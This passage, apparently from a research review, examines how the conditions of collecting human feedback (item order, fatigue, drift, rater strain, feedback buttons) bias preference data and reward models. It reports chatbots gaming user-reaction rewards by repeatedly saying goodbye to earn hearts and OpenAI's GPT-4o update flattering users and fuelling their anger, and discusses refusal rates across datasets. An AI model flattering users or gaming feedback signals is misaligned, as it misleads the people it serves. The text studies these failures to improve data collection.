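This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the raters who got a batch saw its tweets in the same order, whatever their layout. If the tweets near the end happened to be milder, the rates would fall in all five layouts. There were 60 batches, so each place in the order had only 60 different tweets. The published standard errors are about the size they would be if every label were independent. If two raters' labels for the same tweet have a correlation of 0.3, the standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large. The drop for offensive language would then still be 2.5 times its standard error, but the drop for hate speech would be only 1.7 times its standard error.

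Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as the cause, but because the order was fixed, they could not test whether learning or contrast explained the decline instead. The decline was not meaningfully different between raters who saw 100 screens and those who saw 50, so the number of tweets seems to matter more than the number of screens. It is unknown whether the decline continues after 50 tweets, and many raters label far more than that.

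A growing reluctance to apply a label has no direct counterpart when raters choose between two answers, because they judge both at the same time. Fatigue would have to change what raters look for to affect preference labels, for example by making them rely more on length.

If the order is random, this change is spread evenly over all kinds of prompt. But developers often choose the next items by how much the model would learn from them, as in active learning. If difficult medical questions always came last, the reward model could learn tired raters' habits for those questions in particular.

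### The influence of the item before

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, measured how much a rater's previous label predicts the next one. They used a regression of the form

Y_t = β₀ + β₁Y_(t−1) + β₂G_t + error

where Y_t is the rater's label for the current item, Y_(t−1) is the same rater's label for the item before, and G_t is a reference label for the current item. If raters judged every item on its own merits, β₁ would be zero. A negative β₁ suggests contrast, and a positive one suggests assimilation, in which raters pull each score towards the last.

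They found both. In a task that asked which of two events happened first, a version of the regression for two-way choices gave a β₁ of −0.57 for workers who were at least 60% accurate. With that coefficient, a worker who would otherwise have an even chance of giving a particular answer has a 36% chance if they have just given it. Contrast may not be the reason, though, because people also tend to expect the two answers to alternate (the gambler's fallacy).

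When workers rated translations on a 100-point scale, the influence of the previous item (β₁) was positive but small, at 0.03 for reliable workers. It fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because workers needed time to settle on how to use the scale. This influence can therefore depend on position in the batch, which is one reason the effects of position and the previous item are hard to separate.

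Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations above those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging 15 workers' scores only reduced the difference to 0.12, because all of them had seen the sentences in the same order. Part of this difference may have arisen because better translations happened to follow high-scoring ones. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order so that the effect averages out.

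*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one rater noticed feeling more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row, and tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores. Each rater saw the texts in a different random order, so the effect could add to disagreement between raters but was unlikely to push everyone's score for one text the same way.

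Searches in December 2026 found no study that measured contrast between successive comparisons in preference data. Contrast probably affects comparisons less than scores, since an excellent earlier answer makes both of the current ones look worse. The earlier pair could still change what a rater pays attention to. For example, someone who has just caught an invented quotation may check the quotations in the next pair more carefully. Contrast is a greater risk when developers turn separate scores into comparisons, because a rater may have scored one answer after a poor one and the other after a good one.

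*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that raters' inconsistency leaned in a particular direction in two RLHF datasets, which is some evidence that it is more than random noise. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The analysis didn't test order or fatigue, so it doesn't show why those raters were inconsistent.

### Longer runs and falling agreement

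Over a long project, raters may stop considering each item and repeat the same label. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the labels given to 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Three students, all native speakers, labelled the tweets' sentiment in a short training batch and seven main batches.

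The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and the increase was clear for two of the three raters. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of labelling on autopilot. Agreement, measured by a variant of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

Runs also get longer when one label becomes more common, however carefully people work. If a rater gives label k with probability p_k, independently each time, then

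average run length ≈ 1 / (1 − Σ_k p_k²)

The final dataset was about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so the average run of identical labels would be 1.6 by chance. A batch that a rater labelled as 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral would average 1.85. The observed growth in run length could therefore come from a change in the tweets or in how readily raters chose "neutral". Shuffling each rater's labels within a batch and measuring the runs again would show how much of the growth comes from the proportions of labels rather than their order.

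Tweet length and the certainty of the language identification had little or no relation to agreement, which is some evidence that the later tweets weren't simply harder. The raters' schedules are another possible explanation. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Agreement dropped most sharply in the fifth batch, which coincided with deadlines and tests at the students' university.

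The time gap itself may not have caused the disagreement. Gaps averaged less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other changes over the project. Three people working separately would rarely reach the same tweet within a minute of one another, so the students were probably working at the same time on the 901 tweets where this happened, perhaps in the same room, although they couldn't see one another's labels.

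Agreement between the raters also wouldn't have revealed a shift that all three shared, such as gradually starting to call mild complaints neutral. The researchers didn't compare models trained on early and late batches, so the effect on a model is unknown.

### A jump between two days

Researchers can show raters some items twice to detect drift. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues did this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (October 2026), a study of writing style. Two of the researchers read 1,000 passages from scientific papers that contained the phrase "rather than" and marked each use as annoying or legitimate. They didn't know whether a passage came from 2019 or 2026, and each read the passages in a different random order. They worked in two batches on different days, and later labelled another set that also included passages written by AI.

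| 2026 uses marked as annoying | First batch | Second batch | Later set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A1 | 11.5% | 11.6% | 17.9% |
| Rater A2 | 5.6% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

A2's rate rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between the first two batches but was flat within each. An analyst who fitted one line through all of A2's labels would see a gradual rise and might attribute it to growing irritation with the task.

The cause of the jump is uncertain. It is about twice the typical chance error, so it could be due to chance. The second batch also contained a smaller share of 2019 passages, and A2 labelled it after the researchers had analysed the first. A2's rate returned to 5.0% in the later set, which makes a lasting increase in sensitivity unlikely. A1's rate rose only in that later set, so the two raters' rates did not rise at the same time.

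In each batch, 40 early items appeared again later under new identifiers. A2 gave repeated items the same label 84% of the time. Of A2's 80 repeated items, two changed to "annoying" and none changed from it. For A1, three changed to "annoying" and four changed from it. This suggests little drift within a batch. The repeats can't explain a jump between batches, because they apparently stayed in the same batch as the originals.

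Drift appears as label changes that mostly go one way. A changed label alone is not a sign of drift. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* reports that people who label hate speech agree with their own earlier labels significantly less than is usually assumed.

### What random order protects

Because Zamaraeva and colleagues mixed the 2019 and 2026 passages at random, any change in a rater's standard affected both groups. Let p be the rate at which a rater would mark a group's items as annoying under a fixed standard, and let d be the average shift in the rater's standard during a batch. If the shift is the same for both groups, then

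(p₂₀₂₆ + d) − (p₂₀₁₉ + d) = p₂₀₂₆ − p₂₀₁₉

The shift in A2's standard affects each rate but cancels out when the years are compared. A2 found the 2026 uses more annoying than the 2019 uses in both batches, so that comparison is fairly safe. But the share of 2026 uses that annoy A2 could be 5.6% or 10.0%, depending on the day. If A2 had labelled all the 2019 passages on the first day and all the 2026 passages on the second, a 4.4-point shift in standard could have looked like a difference between the years.

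Even with random order, the size of the difference between two groups can change as the rater's standard shifts. A2 marked none of the 2019 uses as annoying in either batch, so the gap between the years grew from 5.6 to 10.0 points. The shift in A2's standard was visible in only one group. Random order makes the comparison fair because both groups are exposed to the same changes in the rater, but the result is still an average over those changes.

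The protection also weakens when researchers combine batches with different mixes. About 60% of the 2019 passages were in the first batch, compared with 39% of the 2026 passages. If A2's standard had shifted by 4.4 points on every passage, combining the batches would have created a false difference of about 0.9 points between the years. Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore recalculated their results within each batch.

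A developer comparing two chatbots can get the same protection by mixing their answers in random order. This is harder with successive versions of a chatbot, because the later versions don't exist when feedback collection begins.

### Collecting feedback while the model changes

Developers often collect feedback in rounds because a reward model becomes less reliable as training changes the texts it scores. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers kept collecting labels during training and retrained the reward model 19 times. This was important for summarisation but not for simpler tasks involving only style.

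For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Over time, raters much more often called two answers nearly equal or said they were unsure, and less often called one significantly better. Meta attributes this change to newer versions of the model writing better answers, which made it harder to pick a winner.

That is plausible, but over the same weeks Meta added raters, existing raters became more familiar with the task, and the conversations grew longer. New raters might be less confident, and long conversations might be harder to compare. Batch number, date and source model all changed together, so we can't tell from the trend alone how much each contributed.

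To separate them, Meta would have needed later raters to judge some of the early pairs again. Let L(i, j) be the share of strong preferences when raters from batch j judge pairs from batch i. The change between batches 1 and 14 has two parts:

L(14, 14) − L(1, 1) = [L(14, 14) − L(1, 14)] + [L(1, 14) − L(1, 1)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the pairs while the raters and the time stay the same. The second is the effect of changes in the raters and their conditions, measured on the same pairs. Suppose strong preferences fell from 40% to 25%, and late raters expressed strong preferences on 34% of the early pairs. The pairs would account for 9 points of the fall and the raters for 6. Without the repeated pairs, L(1, 14) is unknown and only the total fall can be measured.

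Later projects have had the same difficulty. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of preference collection, in which Meta made the prompts more complex as the model improved. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available so far, which mixed labels from different periods.

The questions put to raters sometimes change too. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a Meta chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team revised its questions in response to user feedback, new features and model failures, but always kept two, which asked whether an answer was an unnecessary refusal and whether it repeated a stock pattern. Keeping a question the same removes one source of change, but the characters, conversations and models behind the answers still differ between rounds.

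If both answers in a pair come from the same round, raters who have become stricter don't favour either one. But if raters in later rounds rely more on length, the reward model can learn to rely more on length when it scores answers in the newer chatbot's style, as in the earlier example of a shortened deadline. It will score answers in that style most often in the next stage of training.

### Can strain change what raters reward?

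The effects described so far differ from rater to rater or depend on the order of the items. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose one that could affect a whole workforce for months. They hypothesize that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotions, and delay advice. They call this style "survival level emotional authenticity".

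Strain from distressing material could affect preference labels in two ways. Raters may carry it over from other assignments, such as labelling violent material for a safety filter, in which case their choices should depend on those earlier assignments. It may also build up during preference work when many prompts concern abuse or self-harm. Raters' choices should then shift within a session as distressing prompts make up more of their recent work, which would look much like an effect of position in the batch.

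Randomizing the order of items wouldn't remove the bias caused by strain that lasts for weeks, because the strain affects every item. Measuring agreement between raters wouldn't reveal this bias if people at the same company work under the same conditions. The direct evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it is unclear how often people who compare chatbot answers work under similar conditions.

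The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk infer it partly from attachment research, which suggests that distressed people seek closeness and comfort. But a rater who has read hundreds of messages about crises could become numb to them and prefer a brisk, practical answer.

The paper makes five predictions and describes a pilot study to develop ways of measuring them. It reports a framework and no confirmed effect.

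| Prediction | Could the pilot test it? |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer unconditional validation more as their exposure to distressing content grows | No, this needs company records |
| Affected models show the style mainly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, not on neutral ones | In part, by comparing prompts within each model |
| Models trained with different raters and conditions differ most on emotional prompts | No, this needs models with known differences in raters |
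| Affected models validate more and redirect less when users are distressed | Only whether models differ, not why |
| Affected models offer support more often, and refuse less, when a prompt is on the border of what safety rules allow | Only whether models differ, not why |

The pilot would compare three versions of Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, from successive stages of training. Each would answer 200 prompts five times, giving 3,000 answers. The prompts are divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline safety cases.

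Software would then measure features of the answers, including how early the first validating sentence appears. It would also calculate the ratio (V + 1) / (R + 1), where V is the number of sentences that validate the user's feelings and R is the number that redirect the user to advice or other help. An answer with five validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 3. The researchers would first check whether the measurements are reliable, then whether the features occur together, and finally whether they distinguish emotional prompts from neutral ones and one version of the model from another.

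Even a clear result would provide little evidence about strained raters. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for Tülu 3's newly generated comparisons and some of the answers in its earlier training data. If the emotional style grew stronger after preference training, the model could have learned it from GPT-4o, whose style may have many causes, including deliberate design. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the pilot can't establish where the style came from.

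A direct test would need records of what each rater saw and chose over time, or an experiment comparing raters' choices under neutral and stressful conditions. The experiment would need ethical review because it could retraumatise participants.

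## Paid raters, arena voters and product users

Contractors, visitors to comparison websites and ordinary chatbot users all supply feedback for training, and they seem to want different things. Voters on LMArena (the current name of Chatbot Arena) tend to vote against refusals, while the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, tend to favour refusals of violent or illegal requests. The groups also judged different answers to different questions, so such contrasts may not be due to how each group gave its feedback.

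### How to read preferences out of a dataset

A reward model can predict which answer people will choose, but it doesn't show why. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that describes a dataset's preferences in plain words, without anyone first guessing which features matter. They applied it to seven public datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems.

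The method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, then subtracts answer B's list from answer A's. The result captures how the two answers differ, but a reader can't interpret its individual numbers. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs the difference from 32 features, using only about four for a typical pair. This limit encourages features that each capture one recognisable difference. For the two answers about bread, "uses a list" and "adds practical advice" might both have negative values, because B does both more than A.

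The features have no names, so for each one a language model reads five pairs with high values and describes how the answers differ. Another model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer fits the description better. The researchers keep a description only if these judgments correlate with the feature's values more than expected by chance. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. The average correlation was 0.33, so the descriptions are only approximate.

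Only the last step uses people's choices. For each feature, the researchers fit

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count and α is a constant. Including ℓ means that β estimates the feature's effect between answers of equal length. Without it, a feature that tends to come with long answers could get the credit for their length.

Movva and colleagues report a feature's effect as a change in win rate, which they define as answer A's predicted chance of winning when A shows the feature more, minus A's chance when B shows it more. For refusals on LMArena, the change is −31 points. Because the researchers assigned the labels A and B at random, this means that a refusal wins about 34.5% of the votes at equal length and the other answer wins 65.5%. The 31 points are the difference between these two rates, not a drop from 50%.

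The features capture much of what a reward model can learn from some datasets but little from others. On average, predictions based on them had an area under the ROC curve of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a trained reward model and 0.5 for guessing. They achieved 93% of the reward model's advantage over guessing on LMArena but only 30% on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, so the method may miss most of what a model would learn from that dataset. The method also describes only text, so it could not detect that compar:IA's voters penalized answers shown all at once.

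### What a dataset can measure

Raters can express a preference only between the answers they see. If both answers to a question about abortion decline to discuss it, the choice can't show whether the rater wanted a discussion. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish measurable preferences (the ways the paired answers differ) from expressed preferences (the differences that predict people's choices). Measuring measurable preferences doesn't require labels, so a developer can do it before paying raters.

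Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM took answers from 21 language models, with settings that made the wording vary a lot. The answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers that reflected diverse values. These were fairly consistent in style but differed in content, for example in whether they brought up social justice or took an optimistic view.

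As a result, the two datasets are useful for different questions. PRISM can show how people want a chatbot to handle a contested topic. Its raters disfavoured both answers that declined to give a personal opinion (−14 points) and answers that asserted a definite one (−8). Community Alignment is less informative about refusals and more informative about which considerations people want an answer to include.

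The way the answers were produced can also create a misleading preference. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability did 34 points worse than others. Hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation, because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In the examples Movva and colleagues print, sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the request. Someone who asked for help building a website, for instance, got advice to choose a host that runs on renewable energy. The raters may have preferred answers that stayed on topic, but a reward model could learn to penalise answers about sustainability even when the user asks about it.

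### Opposite preferences

The table shows some of the preferences Movva and colleagues found in five of the datasets. Unlike the other datasets, the Reddit data consists of answers people wrote as comments on the site, with labels that come from upvotes.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
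| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Community Alignment | Suggests practical steps instead of a change of mindset | +17 |

The sizes aren't strictly comparable across datasets, because each dataset had its own autoencoder and features. The researchers therefore used the same 12 features for every dataset and had a language model judge which answer showed more of each feature, in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Some preferences reversed between datasets, such as the one for flippant jokes, which helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while in PRISM informality hurt an answer and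 had the largest effect of all 12 features. A critical stance that emphasised harms did well on Reddit and badly in Community Alignment.

Developers often train on several public datasets at once, and a reward model fits the average of their labels. Suppose half of the comparisons between a refusal and a compliant answer come from LMArena, where refusals win 34.5% of the time, and half come from HH-RLHF, where a 14-point penalty for engaging implies they win 57%. If the requests are similar, refusals win about 46% overall, and the reward model learns a slight preference for complying. It might instead learn to prefer refusals only for prompts that resemble those in HH-RLHF.

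### Several causes for one contrast

Movva and colleagues describe the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

P(prompt) × P(answers | prompt) × P(choice | prompt, answers)

A collection effect changes people's judgments, but differences in prompts or answers can change a dataset's win rates even when everyone's judgments stay the same. Suppose people choose a refusal 90% of the time when a request is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is harmless. In a dataset where 30% of the refusals concern dangerous requests, refusals win 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34% of comparisons. If the share is 80%, they win 74%. The same people, working under the same conditions, would seem to dislike refusals in the first dataset and like them in the second.

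Needless refusals probably don't explain all of LMArena's result. When the researchers read pairs with high values of the refusal feature, they found answers that correctly refused toxic requests, often paired with unsafe answers that most voters chose. However, these were the clearest examples. The feature was present in 16% of the pairs, but a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%, so the average of −31 points probably covers many milder cases, such as partial or evasive answers.

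Even with the same prompts and answers, different raters could make different choices. In Community Alignment, most raters strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. This preference varied with age, gender and education, so two datasets could show different preferences for lists just because their creators recruited different people.

HH-RLHF and LMArena differ in all these ways and in how their feedback was collected. For part of HH-RLHF, raters were instructed to pick the more harmful of two answers, and the dataset treats the other one as preferred. That alone could explain why its labels favour refusals. LMArena's voters usually judge answers to their own prompts, and people who ask for something risky presumably want to get it. The interfaces and the rewards for taking part also differ. Because all of these differ at once, comparing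 the two datasets can't show how much any one condition contributed.

The cause of a preference against refusals may not matter much to a developer deciding whether to use a dataset, because a reward model will learn the preference either way. Movva and colleagues note that a feature needn't cause people's choices for a model to learn it. The cause does matter to a developer who wants to fix the problem, because new instructions won't help if the prompts are causing it.

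### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues tested whether LMArena's votes against refusals affect a trained model. They trained a small reward model on the original votes, then trained others after reversing the votes on the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They reversed up to 1,000 votes, drawn from two public releases that together held about 240,000 before filtering.

On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, the model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, which means it systematically preferred unsafe answers. The model trained with 1,000 of those votes reversed scored 46.2%. On the other parts of the test, including maths and following instructions, the differences in score were within the margin of error.

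This is good evidence that a small set of labels can strongly influence what a reward model learns, because the prompts, answers and training method stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about the effect of collection conditions. The researchers reversed the labels because they decided that refusing was right, and they didn't ask the voters to judge these pairs again on a different screen or with different instructions. The improved model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

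A test on held-out LMArena votes would count an error each time the improved model favoured a proper refusal that voters had rejected.

LMArena also uses its votes to rank chatbots with the Elo system from chess. When the researchers recalculated the ratings with the 1,000 reversed votes, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Under the Elo formula, a chatbot that gains 112 points on an evenly matched rival is expected to beat it 66% of the time.

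### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

In a product, most feedback concerns one answer at a time, and users give it only when they choose to. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested training on such reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a model to predict which messages would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

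Researchers trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and randomly assigned real users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The 95% intervals are about 19% to 37% for the larger gain and 1% to 19% for the smaller one. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

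Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Both versions trained on hearts therefore learned to close conversations, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without that reward. The version that weighted hearts more heavily sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish.

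The way the feedback was collected may well explain this. The heart button is always available, but people tend to use it as they leave, so goodbyes are overrepresented among the positive labels. If Meta had instead asked for reactions after randomly chosen messages, goodbyes might have had less of an advantage. Han and colleagues didn't make that comparison. Their experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can learn a pattern in users' reactions, but the evidence that the button produced the pattern is indirect.

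An evaluation based on hearts would have favoured the chatbot that kept saying goodbye. The score was the average predicted chance of a heart on 10,000 fixed prompts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, it had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users actually gave, and it ranked the version with the highest weight first. Han and colleagues recommend combining the score with separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

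Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's character chatbots, found similar problems with thumbs-up reactions. Users often gave no thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question, but gave one to the concrete answer that followed. Models trained to predict thumbs-up reactions therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.

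The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the answer. This fault may do less damage in the last stage of training, because it shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by a similar amount. If the model gives a bonus for flattery, however, a chatbot can raise its score by adding flattery to almost any answer.

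Nie and colleagues used the predictions only as an extra score when choosing which of the chatbot's answers to train on. They decided against using thumbs ratings directly as a reward in reinforcement learning.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined this signal with other changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

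OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the chatbot's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

The problem got through several layers of testing.

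| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs, side-by-side choices and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
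| Test for sycophancy | – | Not yet part of the release process |

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The side-by-side choices were collected differently, but they came from the same users and also recorded what people liked at the time.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the decision in more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions, and one known internally as HH stood out in the user trial because people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users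 in exaggerated language.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that, before the release, the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. According to both accounts, OpenAI released the update because the results from users were good.

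In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to giving hands-on testing more weight and to blocking a release over problems of behaviour or personality, even when user trials looked good. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was getting better at measuring long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment.

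### How much the thumbs explain

The update clearly made ChatGPT more sycophantic, but the role of the thumbs ratings is less certain. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes had weakened the main reward and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account gives results for a version trained with all the other changes but without the thumbs ratings, which would be the most direct test.

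The March version that OpenAI restored may also have been too sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among them. If OpenAI introduced the thumbs reward only in April, some of the sycophancy must have had another cause. But the March version isn't a clean comparison, because OpenAI's first statement suggests that the company already used thumbs in some form to shape its models' behaviour.

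Han and colleagues' experiment makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible. It varied only the weight given to users' reactions, and the chatbot became more cheerful and more likely to end conversations. But the experiment used heart reactions instead of thumbs ratings, tested another company's chatbot, and didn't measure whether the chatbot agreed with users' mistakes.

Even if the thumbs reward was the main cause, the design of the button may not explain the flattery. People may like flattery however a developer asks for their opinion, and users in OpenAI's trial also preferred HH's answers. To show that the collection method matters, a study would have to ask comparable users about the same answers in different ways and find that they judged flattery differently. OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback suggests one such test, in which users could rate some answers immediately and others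 a week later, when they know whether the advice worked. If the flattering answers lost their advantage after a week, the timing of the request would be at least partly responsible.

### What users think a thumb means

Users don't always agree on what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is for. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a joint project with eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied feedback buttons. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features, eight of which had no way to give feedback. The other 32 almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. Some asked for both on their website but only for negative feedback on a phone.

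Such differences can change the labels even if people are equally satisfied everywhere. Let q be the share of answers that please users, u the probability that a pleased user presses thumbs-up, and d the probability that a displeased one presses thumbs-down. Then

share of ratings that are positive = qu / (qu + (1 − q)d)

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers please users, on the website and on phones alike, and 4% of displeased users press thumbs-down. If 1% of pleased users on the website press thumbs-up, half of the website's ratings are positive. If the phone version hides the thumbs-up in a menu and only 0.25% of pleased users press it, only 20% of the phone ratings are positive. If the chatbot also writes shorter answers on phones, a reward model trained on all the ratings could learn that short answers are worse.

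Frik and colleagues also asked 13 eBay users to imagine a problem with an AI feature and report it through a prototype. Everyone noticed the thumbs when they were below the AI's output. But when a feature produced both text and a list of recommended products, people disagreed about whether the thumbs applied to the products alone, the products and the text, or the whole feature. A developer who treats every thumbs-down as a rating of the text would then penalise some good text because of bad recommendations.

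Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may also miss the most serious problems. Some participants who had to report something potentially harmful looked for a separate reporting option instead, often because they thought the thumbs were just a vote. Several of the existing products had a separate route for legal complaints. If the developer trains only on thumbs, the reward model isn't trained on these reports, and the data understates how much users dislike harmful answers.

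The reasons users can select have a similar effect. The lists in existing products always covered output quality, such as accuracy and tone, but only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content. Frik and colleagues warn that users may not realise that a company wants to hear about problems its list leaves out. Their tests were small, used imagined problems and involved only eBay customers, so they are better for identifying possible misunderstandings than for estimating how common these are.

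In an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% contained feedback in the user's messages, and that feedback was often as vague as "wrong". Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who cite this analysis in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 regular chatbot users about what kept them from giving feedback, then built an interface with six aids for giving it. The 20 people who tried both this interface and ordinary ChatGPT gave more frequent and more useful feedback with the aids.

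Neither team trained a model on the feedback it collected, so it is unknown whether better feedback tools would improve chatbots. A thumbs-down alone can't distinguish a factual error from an unwelcome tone, and more detailed feedback should make that easier. But tools that suggest what to say could also steer users towards particular complaints, much as a checklist of errors seemed to affect the overall scores crowdworkers gave.

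## Which audits can detect a collection effect

Developers can find a few collection effects in existing data, but most audits require them to vary something on purpose. The table compares seven audits.

| Audit | What to log or randomise | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Rater identifiers, and the time of each showing | Guessing, weak preferences and drift | Any effect that is the same both times |
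| Reworded or reordered items | The version each rater saw, chosen at random | Sensitivity to wording or position | Effects of anything that stayed the same |
| Random assignment to conditions, with cross-condition tests | The condition of every label, chosen at random | Changes in labels and, after training, in models | Conditions that nobody varied, and which condition is better |
| A classifier that predicts the condition from the item and label | The condition of every label, ideally with the same items under each | Differences nobody thought to look for | The cause of a difference, and small differences when data is scarce |
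| Edited answer pairs | The one feature that each edit changes | How much a rater or model relies on that feature | Other features, and where the reliance came from |
| Comparison with verified answers | Correct answers from outside the rating process | Errors and their direction | Effects on matters of taste |
| Feature regression | The features of both answers, and the condition | Which features raters reward under each condition | Anything missing from the list of features |

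High reliability within each condition does not show whether the conditions changed people's judgments. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, people judged the same comparisons with and without a label that marked the advertisement. The researchers repeatedly split the judgments into random halves and checked whether the halves gave the same overall preferences. Reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it, close to the maximum of 1. Both figures could be this high whether or not the label changed people's choices, so detecting its effect requires comparing the two sets of judgments.

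A feature regression like the one Movva and colleagues used shows what raters reward, but it doesn't show whether a collection condition is responsible. An analyst can test this by adding a term for the condition:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + δcz)

The variable z is how much more answer A shows the feature than answer B does, and c is 1 for labels collected under the condition and 0 for the rest. The coefficient δ measures how much the condition changes the feature's effect. In the invented example of hurried raters, fitting both features together would give a δ of about +0.9 for length and −0.9 for accuracy. If raters or items weren't assigned at random, δ could also reflect differences between the raters or items themselves.

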